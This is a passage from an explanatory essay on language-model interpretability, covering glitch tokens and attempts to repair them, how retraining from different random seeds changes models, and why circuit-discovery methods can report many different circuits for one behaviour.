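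If this account is right, GPT-3 wrote "banana" and not "robot" partly because of something outside the model, the number of other requests on the server. Even a complete explanation of the weights could predict only that the two words were almost equally likely.

### How many tokens fail today

Language models still have glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it character by character, and count its characters. It labelled a token a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's. The highest share was 19.50%, in an older Mistral model.

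These percentages are far higher than Land and Bartolo's. For Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size as its successor's, Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens, or 0.4%. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Land and Bartolo used prompts that made repetition as easy as possible and set a strict threshold, whereas Tang and colleagues counted a single wrong answer as a failure. A model that repeats "bsite" as "website" fails Tang and colleagues' test, although this error isn't mysterious and doesn't show that the token was missing from training.

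Spelling and counting are also harder than repeating. The model receives "rastructure" as a single unit that doesn't show it has eleven letters. It has to learn this in training, for instance from text that spells the word out, so it can use a token correctly in sentences and still miscount its letters. If we include only repetition failures, the figure drops to 9.1% for Llama and 6.8% for Qwen. About a quarter of Llama's glitch tokens fail only the counting test.

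Tang and colleagues reply that the models count correctly for at least 80% of their vocabularies, so the failures cannot be just a general inability to count. This is a fair point, but it does not show that the failing tokens were rare in training. Model size evidently also matters. Llama-3.1-70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B model but 28% fewer glitch tokens, which would be surprising if only the strings in the training text mattered.

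The label has been used loosely in other ways too. Tang and colleagues name Claude Opus 5 as a current model with glitch tokens, but the page they cite, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a different problem. When users sent the unfinished phrase "see the below" followed by a dash, the model often invented the missing text, much as a base model continues a document. The phrase is made of ordinary words, so the behaviour isn't evidence of under-trained tokens.

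The evidence is better for OpenAI's models. GPT-5 has the same tokenizer as gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025, so anyone can use the embeddings of gpt-oss to look for suspicious tokens in GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word meaning "people", apparently keeping some of the original meaning.

Weight decay does not fully explain the embeddings of gpt-oss, however. Some tokens have very short embeddings, as expected, but some phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites have unusually long ones, yet can also cause errors. GPT-5 translated some of these phrases correctly but consistently failed on others. OpenAI's models tended to do better on phrases that appear more often on the code-sharing site GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448), which suggests that these tokens appeared in training, but rarely. Nobody has explained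 why their embeddings grew so long.

### Where the fault lies

Attempts to repair glitch tokens provide some evidence about where in the network the problem is. If changing one small part of a model fixes a failure, the rest doesn't need to change. Researchers have tried four kinds of repair.

*GlitchProber* (2024) finds neurons in the later MLP layers that are almost always on or almost always off for normal tokens, and moves their activations back towards the usual values when a glitch token disturbs them.

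*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GlitchEdit, a training-free method that blends a glitch token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens.

*GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds a small LoRA branch to the later MLP layers and trains it on glitch tokens paired with the correct answers. A gate switches the branch on only when the input contains a glitch token, so other inputs pass through the original model.

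GlitchPatch changes how the text is split without changing the model. For each glitch token, it tests up to eight sequences of normal tokens that spell the same string, then replaces the glitch token with one of them. Tang and colleagues compared all four repairs on the same ten models and counted a token as fixed if it passed all three tests afterwards.

| What the repair changes | Average share of glitch tokens fixed |
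|---|---|
| Activations of selected neurons in later layers | 24.63% |
| The token's embedding | 58.39% |
| Later MLP layers, through a gated LoRA branch | 70.73% |
| The split of the text into tokens | 85.10% |

The most informative result is that the model handles most of the strings correctly once they are split into different tokens, even though the weights and the text are unchanged. In those cases, the rest of the network could already do the task, and the failure came from the original token. The embedding results support the same conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, a token's embedding is only 4,096 of the model's eight billion numbers, yet changing the embedding alone fixed 59% of the model's glitch tokens.

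The 85.10% figure slightly overstates how well splitting works, because it depends on searching for a good split. Undoing the last merge that formed each token fixed only 38 to 44% in the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it. So a sequence can fail even when all its tokens are normal, perhaps because the word rarely appeared in that form in the training data. A further 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens, mostly single bytes and other short units, cannot be split into normal tokens.

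The LoRA repair doesn't show that the fault lies in the later layers. Fan and colleagues did find that activations for glitch and normal tokens differ increasingly with depth, especially inside the MLPs. But a bad embedding would have the same effect, since each layer works with what the earlier ones have added to the residual stream. The LoRA branch was also trained on correct answers, so it may have learned to compensate for an error that arises earlier.

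The poor result for correcting activations is harder to interpret. By the later layers, the disturbance may have spread to too many neurons for correcting a small selection to undo it, as one would expect if a compact cause had diffuse effects. Or the method may have selected the wrong neurons. *GlitchProber* reports an average repair rate of 50.06% on its own set of models, about twice what Tang and colleagues measured.

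### Why "distribute"?

Models fail on many glitch tokens because the training text hardly contained them, so their embeddings stayed close to where initialization and weight decay left them. The repairs are good evidence that the failure starts with the token in most cases, even under the broad definition, but none of this predicts which wrong word the model will output.

There may be no short explanation of what a model outputs in response to a glitch token. Gradient descent adjusts a network's responses to the embeddings it receives in training. If the network never receives the embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp", no training step adjusts its response to that embedding, and the response is a side effect of weights set for other text. Anyone with the weights can still compute the output by running the embedding through every layer. But nothing in training pushed this computation to be simple,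 so a summary of it might have to be about as long as the network.

This is an inference, because none of these studies traced a word like "distribute" back through the layers, by activation patching or any other method. Outsiders could not have done so, since they didn't have the weights of that version of ChatGPT. Until somebody tries this on an open model, the lack of a known mechanism for the wrong words is weak evidence that none exists.

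Some of the errors also have an obvious pattern. "Website" for "bsite" completes the fragment to the word it usually belongs to. GPT-3 answered "InstoreAndOnline" with words such as "Institute" and "Instruction", which begin with the same letters, and its answers to " Skydragon" included "Dragons". GPT-5's "people" for "population" preserves part of the meaning. Perhaps a token that occurred a few times in training acquires an embedding that contains some information, which the error reflects. If so, wrong answers should become less predictable as tokens become rarer. Researchers could check this with OLMo, because its token counts are known.

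The remaining errors are few enough to list. Picking one token out of 50,257 takes $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits. If each of the 133 "truly weird" tokens had one fixed, single-token answer, listing the answers would take about 2,100 bits, or 260 bytes. Describing even a modest circuit would take far more. As with the goblins, a circuit would have to predict something more than the list does, such as the answers to untested tokens, to justify its length.

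Such a list would also soon go out of date. At first ChatGPT repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers". A couple of weeks later it answered "406", and after that it stalled when it reached the word. OpenAI was changing the system frequently at the time, and by 14 February 2023 it had apparently patched the problem. The token's history had not changed in those weeks, so the choice of "Followers" must have depended on details that a routine update could alter.

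The most direct test would be to train an open model several times on the same text, with a different seed each time, and ask each copy to repeat a set of under-trained tokens. If most copies gave the same wrong word for a given token, the cause would have to be something they share, such as the data or the tokenizer. If each copy gave a different wrong word, the choice of word would depend on the seed.

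## What changes when a model is trained again from another seed

Nobody has published that test on under-trained tokens, but several groups have compared models trained from different seeds with the same architecture, data and training settings. Any differences between these models are due to chance.

The starting weights and the order of the data can have separate seeds. If both seeds change at once, the comparison shows how much chance matters overall, but not whether the weights or the data order made the difference. To find out whether a behaviour depends on the starting weights, researchers have to change them and keep the text and its order the same. Few studies have done this. In October 2026, one well-known set of models built for this purpose turned out to have the wrong starting weights.

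### Favourite tokens before any training

An untrained model can already favour one token, and the favourite can change with the seed. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed sequences of random tokens to untrained models and recorded which token got the highest score. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights and seed 43, one token came first for 10.2% of 10,000 sequences. With seed 42, a different token came first most often, at 6.35%. If all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely to come first, each would do so about once in 50,000 sequences. Both versions had the same token embeddings, so the difference came from the layers between input and output.

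The effect was far weaker in a small LLaMA-style model. Its favourite came first only 6 to 9 times in 10,000, and in three of the six trials a count that high would occur by chance about 3% of the time. A small GPT-2-style model had strong preferences, but for one of the two seeds the favourite changed with input length.

Li and colleagues explain the preferences by what the MLPs do to unrelated inputs. An MLP multiplies its input by a random matrix and then applies a simple function to each number. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Let $a$ and $b$ be matching entries for two unrelated inputs, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Before ReLU, their product averages zero, so the two vectors are close to perpendicular. After ReLU no entry is negative, and the expected cosine similarity of the vectors is about

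$$\frac{E[\mathrm{ReLU}(a)]\,E[\mathrm{ReLU}(b)]}{E[\mathrm{ReLU}(a)^2]} = \frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32$$

Each additional MLP pushes the vectors closer together. Attention adds to this, because an untrained head roughly averages all the positions it can attend to. Averaging $T$ positions keeps what they have in common and shrinks the rest, which raises the similarity from $1/\pi$ to $T/(T+\pi-1)$, or 0.98 for 128 positions. Real transformers contain other parts that dampen the effect, and in a full 12-layer model the average similarity was 0.46. When Li and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh, which treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, the similarity stayed near zero.

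By the last layer, the vectors for all inputs point partly in one shared direction, and tokens whose embeddings point that way get high scores. In 76% of 100 untrained models, the token best aligned with the shared direction was the favourite. The random weights determine this direction, so nobody can identify the favourite without generating the weights and running the model.

A behaviour can change with the seed and still have a compact mechanism. In this example, the favourite token depends entirely on chance, yet in most cases one direction is enough to pick it out.

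### Detecting the seed after training

Training changes a model's predictions almost completely, but Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *SeedPrints* that a trace of the untrained model's preferences survives. They used this trace to test whether two models descend from the same starting weights.

The researchers give both models the same random inputs. They use random vectors in place of token embeddings, so that neither model can have met the inputs in training. For each model they find the outputs with the lowest average scores, then keep the outputs that appear on both lists. (The lowest scores work better than the highest because they stay more stable during training.) For each remaining output, they check whether the two models rank the inputs in the same order, using Kendall's tau:

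$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of input pairs that both models rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. Unrelated models should give values scattered around zero. The last step compares the values with ones computed from random numbers. If values this high would arise by chance less than 1% of the time ($p < 0.01$), the test counts the models as related.

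Tong and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models from four seeds on the same 10 billion or so tokens of web text, in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Their test matched every trained model to its own starting weights, with p-values between about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.007. It found no match in four comparisons between a trained model and another model's starting weights, although one p-value was as low as 0.035. Four existing methods for tracing a model's origin failed to tell the seeds apart. Four seeds is a small sample, but because the data order was fixed, the result is good evidence that the starting weights themselves leave a trace in the trained model.

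The trace of the starting point is extremely faint, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.006 between it and the trained model. This means the two models put a pair of inputs in the same order 50.3% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance. With 10,000 inputs, the tau for a single output varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $2/(3\sqrt{10{,}000}) \approx 0.0067$, which is larger than the effect itself. The test works by pooling a lot of weak evidence. Averaging over 100 outputs would reduce the chance variation to about 0.0007 if the outputs varied independently, making 0.006 stand out clearly.

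SeedPrints also recognizes models after heavy fine-tuning. Tong and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with five models that other developers had made by training it on between 5 million and 500 billion more tokens. The method matched all five to Llama-2-7B, though the evidence was much weaker for the two with the most training ($p = 0.0005$ after 48 billion tokens and 0.002 after 500 billion). On LeafBench, a benchmark with 58 models and 696 pairs, the method had an AUC of 0.992, which is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than an unrelated one.

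These last results provide little evidence about initialization, however, because the fine-tuned models were compared with the finished Llama-2-7B rather than its starting weights, and had also inherited what the base model learned in training. Two of the methods that failed to distinguish seeds scored 0.994 and 0.995 on the same benchmark. According to the version of the paper published at ICLR 2026, detection is considerably easier after fine-tuning, and the seed's biases are weak in magnitude.

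### From a trace to behaviour

No user would notice a shift of 0.3 percentage points in how a model ranks meaningless inputs. But the seed can also send training along a different path. The finished models might then behave quite differently, even if their starting preferences were no longer recognizable.

There is some evidence of this in ordinary text. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that text from models trained on exactly the same data can still be traced to the model that wrote it. A change of seed alone can produce these fingerprints, as can differences in model size or training settings. Readers may not notice such statistical differences, and the differences need not come from the starting preferences.

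Li and colleagues connect the starting state to a behaviour of trained networks that appears with every seed. In many language models, attention heads put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. An untrained head averages the positions it can see, so its output at position $i$ has only $1/i$ of the variance of its output at the first position, which makes the first position unusual from the start. Li and colleagues trained a small model with a correction that evens out the variance, and attention sinks almost vanished, with little change in how well the model predicted text. But the correction stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment does not prove that the starting state causes the sinks. If Li and colleagues are right, initialization explains this behaviour, and the explanation is short because it does not depend on the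 particular random numbers drawn.

### Fifty training runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of retrained language models. It adds 45 training runs to the Pythia models from the nonprofit EleutherAI, using nine new seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the original models included, there are ten models of each size. The release includes 154 snapshots from each run, called checkpoints, so that others can see when differences arise.

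The new seeds change the starting weights and the data order together. They also change how documents are packed into training sequences, so two models of the same size never train on exactly the same sequences.

Most of the runs reached very similar scores. Van der Wal and colleagues compared them on four multiple-choice and word-prediction tests on which all the models scored better than chance. Only two runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were models with 410 million weights, trained from seeds 3 and 4.

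Similar scores do not mean similar answers, though. To compare individual answers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, models from different seeds had a kappa of about 0.5. If a test has four options and chance agreement is 25%, this means that two models choose the same answer to 62.5% of the questions and different answers to the other 37.5%. These models are weak by any current standard, and much of the disagreement may be between guesses. Still, a benchmark score can stay almost constant across seeds while the answers behind it change a lot.

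Measures of gender bias varied considerably between seeds, which would matter to users if the variation were real. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the variation comes mostly from small and poorly designed tests.

The two outlier runs had sudden spikes in training loss and sharp drops in performance. To find out when they went wrong, the researchers summarized the weights at each checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as their average size and variance, and fitted a model that sorts the checkpoints into five states. The normal runs moved through the states in order. The outliers entered one state too early, skipped the next and later returned to an earlier one. They departed from the normal order long before their performance dropped.

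Here too, a result that depends on chance has a fairly short description, at least of its symptoms. That description is less useful for forecasting, because the researchers could predict a run's final performance reliably only after 120,000 of its 143,000 steps. The experiment also does not show whether the starting weights or the data order caused the trouble, because both had changed.

### Four phases of agreement

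Kappa only registers which answer a model picks. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' full probabilities for the next token, using five of the PolyPythias seeds at each size. For two models with predictions $p$ and $q$, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{s} p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

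where the sum runs over every token $s$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the predictions are identical. If one model gives two words 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over 4,662 positions in real text and followed it through training.

| Training steps | What happens between seeds | What the models are learning |
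|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Little change | Almost nothing; predictions are close to uniform |
| 16 to 256 | Models quickly become more alike | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Models quickly become less alike | To use the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Larger models slowly become more alike again | To use it better |

Because an untrained model's predictions are nearly uniform, the token it most often ranks first can have only a slightly higher probability than the others.

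The third phase is the most surprising because the models' predictions move closer to the real distribution of text throughout it, even as they move further from each other. There are evidently many ways to start using context, and chance affects which one a model learns first. The final phase begins at about the time induction heads form. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilize training, but so far they have only observed that the timing coincides.

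Larger models from different seeds converged faster in the final phase of training. The smallest hardly converged in that phase, and at the end of training they differed about as much as they had before it. Models from different seeds converged well on common tokens and on words such as "the" or "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they ended up further apart than they had started.

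This fits the idea that chance has more influence where the training data constrain the model less, as glitch tokens would suggest. But Fehlauer and colleagues measured predictions where the next token was rare, while glitch tokens cause trouble when they appear in the input. PolyPythias would allow a direct test, since it provides ten models of each size with the same vocabulary. There may be few suitable tokens, however, since Land and Bartolo found few in GPT-NeoX 20B.

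The phases may be partly specific to this setup. The learning rate rises gradually over the early steps, when the models change most, and the text was all English. Fehlauer and colleagues also saw a sharp divergence followed by slow reconvergence in another set of models, which fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. The available checkpoints for those models were too sparse to show the first two phases.

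### The models that did not have new starting weights

PolyPythias also includes models meant to separate the effects of starting weights from those of data order. Three "data-seed" models with 160 million weights were supposed to keep the starting weights of the original Pythia-160M and change the data order. Three "weight-seed" models of the same size were supposed to keep the data order and change the starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that the weight-seed models do not have different starting weights.

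The first checkpoint of each weight-seed model, saved before training, contains new random weights. But at the next checkpoint, one step later, the weights exactly match those of Pythia-160M, so something had evidently reset them. To confirm that the finished models descend from the reset weights, Tang, Anand and Paulo looked at embeddings that exist only as padding and are never used for any text. Unused embeddings can shrink in training but keep their direction. In all three finished models, each of these embeddings points in the same direction as it did just after the reset.

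| Models | Starting weights | Data order |
|---|---|---|
| Main PolyPythias runs | Different | Different |
| Data-seed models | Same | Different |
| Weight-seed models, as described | Different | Same |
| Weight-seed models, as released | Same | Same |

The weight-seed models cannot support conclusions about initialization, but the main comparisons in PolyPythias and in Fehlauer and colleagues' work do not use those models. Tang, Anand and Paulo also checked three of the main runs at this size and found that their starting weights do differ. They have since trained two replacements for the weight-seed models, with new starting weights and the original data order.

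The mistake also showed how far small differences early in training can move a model's final weights. The weight-seed models have the same starting weights and data order as Pythia-160M, so they should have been near copies of it. But the training algorithm, Adam, uses running averages of past gradients to decide how far to move each weight. Its first gradient came from the new random weights, and its averages kept that gradient after the reset. Apart from small numerical differences, this leftover from one step out of 143,000 was the only difference between these models' training and the original's. By the end, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of the models trained on the data in a different order.

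Even training with the same seeds does not guarantee the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo retrained Pythia-160M with the original seeds and the original version of the code, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32, which changes the rounding errors. Judging by how readily traits pass between the original and the rerun, they differed about as much as two models with the same starting weights but different data orders.

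"The seed" is shorthand for a longer list of factors that includes the hardware and the software version. If a behaviour changes when the starting weights change, any tiny disturbance might have changed it too. To show that the behaviour depends on the initialization, researchers need a control in which the starting weights stay the same and something trivial differs. SeedPrints avoids this problem by matching each trained model to its own starting weights, since a general sensitivity to disturbances would not produce such a match.

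### Which parts of the network vary

Two networks can have very different weights and still do the same thing. Swapping two attention heads in the same layer, together with all their connections, moves every weight in those heads but does not change the output. To compare runs, researchers therefore have to match parts by what they do.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) measures how much attention heads differ between GPT-style models trained from different seeds. Heads in the middle layers varied most between runs, and deeper models varied more. The residual stream was much more stable than the heads.

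The runs may divide the same computation differently among their attention heads. If two heads in one model add the same total to the residual stream as three heads in another, no head in the first has an exact counterpart in the second, yet later layers receive nearly the same vector. The study's results fit this explanation but do not establish it. If it is right, a description of what the residual stream contains could hold for every seed, even though a list of the heads that produce those contents would apply to only one model.

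The variation is not confined to heads that hardly matter. In later layers, the unstable heads had more influence within their layer. So a researcher who finds an important head in one model cannot assume that a retrained copy has a similar one. (Some apparent differences between circuits come from the tools that search for them, which is a separate problem.)

The amount of variation also depends on how the model is trained. Attention heads were substantially more stable across runs when training used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step. Such choices may not appreciably affect performance, so benchmark scores might not reveal that a behaviour's mechanism is shared across runs under one training recipe but particular to a single run under another.

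Parts of different models can also correspond in when they appear during training or where they are in the network. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied heads that seem to help a model settle which sense of an ambiguous word is meant, for example by attending to "river" when the model reads "bank". Candidate heads began to appear at similar points in training in two Pythia models, one with 14 million weights and the other with 410 million. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, so Rivière and Trott designed a comparison of nine seeds of the 14-million-weight model at all 154 checkpoints. It tracks when the heads appear separately from where they are in the network.

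If a type of attention head appears at the same stage in every run but in different places, the data and the architecture probably explain why the model has such heads, while only chance explains why a particular head takes on that role. Induction heads seem to be an example, since their positions vary between runs but their rule stays the same.

### What is shared, and how far it extends

In the small models studied so far, training follows the same broad outline across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models began to give non-random answers after about 1,000 steps, whatever their size or seed. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical and semantic information from the models' activations. The amount the probes could recover rose along similar paths across seeds and sizes. The information is therefore present in every run, but different runs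 may store it differently.

The details that change are which of several plausible answers a model picks, its probabilities for rare words, and which attention heads perform which part of a computation. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in particular may be another such detail, but none of the experiments tested anything like a verbal tic. They studied base models, and ChatGPT picked up the habit in later training, which involves its own random choices.

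Little of this evidence comes from large models. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million weights, and the SeedPrints tests that compare trained models with their own starting weights also used small models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten Llama-2-style models with 7 billion weights, trained from different seeds on 210 billion tokens, but its developers have not released the checkpoints. Frontier models are far larger, and few developers would pay for a second full training run just to see what changes.

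Among small models, the larger ones agree more in their predictions across seeds, which suggests that frontier models trained from different seeds might behave very much alike. But attention heads vary more between runs in the deeper models. If both trends continue, two frontier models could give nearly the same answers using different parts, and a circuit found in one would be weaker evidence about the other than their similar behaviour suggests.

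## Why one model can yield several different circuits

Two researchers can study the same trained model and still report different circuits for the same behaviour. The difference comes from the analysis: which examples they used, how they disabled components, and where they set the threshold for counting a component as important. This makes it hard to tell whether a behaviour is diffuse, because circuits that change with every search could result from either a diffuse mechanism or a noisy search method.

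### From a task to a circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual workflow for finding circuits. Researchers choose a task and write a set of prompts that represent it. A popular task is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "Ana and Tom came home, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Ana". The researchers pair each prompt with a corrupted version that leads to a different answer, for instance by changing the names.

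The researchers then treat the attention heads and MLPs as the nodes of a graph, whose edges are the connections between them. By a common count, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Activation patching gives each edge $e$ a score for its causal effect:

$$S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $x'$ is its corrupted version, $M_e$ is what the edge carries, and $Y$ measures the output, such as the score of "Ana" minus the score of "Tom". A sharp drop in $Y$ means the edge matters for this prompt.

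Exact scores require running the model again for every edge and every prompt, so most researchers estimate them from gradients, using edge attribution patching (EAP) or one of its variants. They average each edge's score over the prompts, keep the top edges and ablate the rest. To test what remains, they compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

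where $m$ is performance on the task and "nothing" means the model with every edge ablated. They typically keep enough edges to reach at least 0.8.

The standard way to compare two circuits is the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. The index is strict, so two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 score only 72/128, or 0.56.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

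Even with perfect measurements, this procedure can yield several circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation identifiable if only one candidate meets the criteria for a valid explanation.

Researchers studied a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested every possible circuit inside it and found 85 that always gave the right answer with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. On average, 536 readings per circuit fitted the activations perfectly, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

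Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tried two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed. Both passed the causal test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing, since the count was not limited to the smallest circuits. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still does not identify a single explanation. XOR also leaves very little to explain, because it has only four input-output pairs. The number of valid explanations fell when the team trained networks on up to four logic gates at once, but it rose steeply with network size, from a median of 38 circuit readings with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

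The researchers could not search a large network in full, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of one that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these.

A network with 45,500 short explanations is not diffuse, because a diffuse network has none. Any of these explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control the output, just as physicists can use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian form of mechanics. But it is misleading to find one circuit and call it *the* mechanism.

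Language models also have alternative circuits of this kind. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that seemed to explain a model's answers and tested every subset of each group, in models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If this holds more widely, the strange answers to glitch tokens may be especially hard to attribute to one set of neurons.

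### Scores that change with the prompt

Real circuit searches add measurement error to this ambiguity. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) reports exact scores for the edges of GPT-2 small, computed separately for each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean, the same ratio as for an edge that scores 1 on 80% of prompts and 0 on the rest. With the faster EAP estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

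Averaging should remove much of this variation. If an edge's score has a standard deviation of half its mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the error to about 5%. But the researcher then has to choose a cutoff in the ranking, and if hundreds of edges near the cutoff have similar scores, errors of 5% are enough to change which ones stay. A diffuse mechanism would produce many such similar scores, so unstable circuits can result from the mechanism as well as from noise.

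To measure the instability, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and extracted a circuit from each. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56. It rose to about 0.8 when they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones.

Changing the settings could have a larger effect. One task asks the model to complete a range of years with a later year. In a Llama model with about a billion weights, two versions of the method found circuits of 10 and 28 edges for this task. The reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared three edges. Yet they matched the full model about equally well, giving a different answer on 20% and 19% of prompts.

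Other examples in the same study are less informative. On indirect object identification, two circuits for this Llama model had only one edge in common, but each disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Since neither circuit explains the behaviour, the difference between them matters little.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, in which several circuits satisfy the criteria equally well. More prompts or better estimates might fix instability, but they would not fix non-identifiability. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

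### Thousands of defensible analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, varying seven kinds of choice in combination: how to score edges, how to ablate them, how to corrupt the prompts, how to measure success, where to set the cut-off, how to word the prompts, and which seed to use for sampling the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 yielded a circuit.

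A program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The statement identified the part of the network that contained most of the circuit and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) described a distributed mechanism in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) described a sparse mechanism in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits overlapped by 4% or less.

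The same behaviour in the same model looked compact or diffuse depending on the settings of the analysis. Summed over all layers, the mechanism was labelled distributed in 49% of the analyses and sparse in 38%. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, which is nearly a third of the model.

No single setting accounted for all the differences. The measure of success had the most influence, but when Mahale compared only analyses that used the same measure, their statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs. When circuit size was held fixed and the statements covered only location, they differed in 27.1% of pairs. For random sets of edges of the same sizes, the figure was 38.2%, so the searches did detect something real about the model.

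Mahale lists several conclusions that the results do not support. One is that circuits are no better than random sets of edges. Another is that random seeds are the problem; the seed only selected the prompts, and fixing it changed almost nothing. Mahale also rejects the interpretation that the statements vary while the mechanisms stay the same, and the interpretation that every search finds the same mechanism in a different form. Finally, the results support no conclusion about scale, because the study covers one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160M was planned but had not been run as of August 2026.

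The surviving analyses are also an uneven sample. The cut-off rule discarded 63 to 78% of the circuits from three of the four measures of success but almost none from the fourth, so more than half of the circuits in the comparison come from that fourth measure.

Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. When a model has redundant components, the ones sufficient to restore a behaviour may not be necessary for it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports that the choice of measure can even reverse the judgement of how good a circuit is. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with ones from other inputs.

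### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with few edges in common might still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The model sees five random words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The researchers used four sets of words, grouped by how common the words are, and a control set that mixed them. They extracted three circuits per set from each model, 75 in total.

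Their search method, ACDC, starts from the whole model and removes edges whose ablation barely changes the output. The circuits looked specialized. In the largest model, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands, a small but statistically clear difference.

If the circuits were specialized, the edges found only with rare words should help mainly with rare words. Makou and colleagues added the edges specific to one set to the edges common to all five. The added edges improved accuracy on the other sets 81 to 97% as much as on the set they came from. In all but the smallest model, edges found in most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The specific edges did nothing on their own, and only 1 or 2% of them appeared in all three extractions.

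Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. In their account, the model has redundant routes for the same information, so the algorithm has to keep only some of them, and small differences in the prompts determine which. All five sets shared 85 to 100% of the connections between previous-token heads and induction heads, which do the copying.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and giving a memorized answer after another. They confirmed by ablation that six of these networks used different components for the two rules. The same pipeline detected differences both in the circuits' edges and in what the circuits could do. The main experiment could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points,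 and it did not look for specialization at particular word positions or in features inside a component.

Mahale argues that this objection does not apply to the GPT-2 results. Circuits with the same function should get the same prompts right, but after correction for chance their agreement was almost zero (a kappa of 0.015). The low accuracy of some circuits weakens this argument. The least accurate groups were right on only about half of the prompts, which is what guessing would give if the score is a choice between two names. Circuits that fail on different prompts are not competing explanations of how the model succeeds. Makou and colleagues, by contrast, compared circuits that nearly all recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

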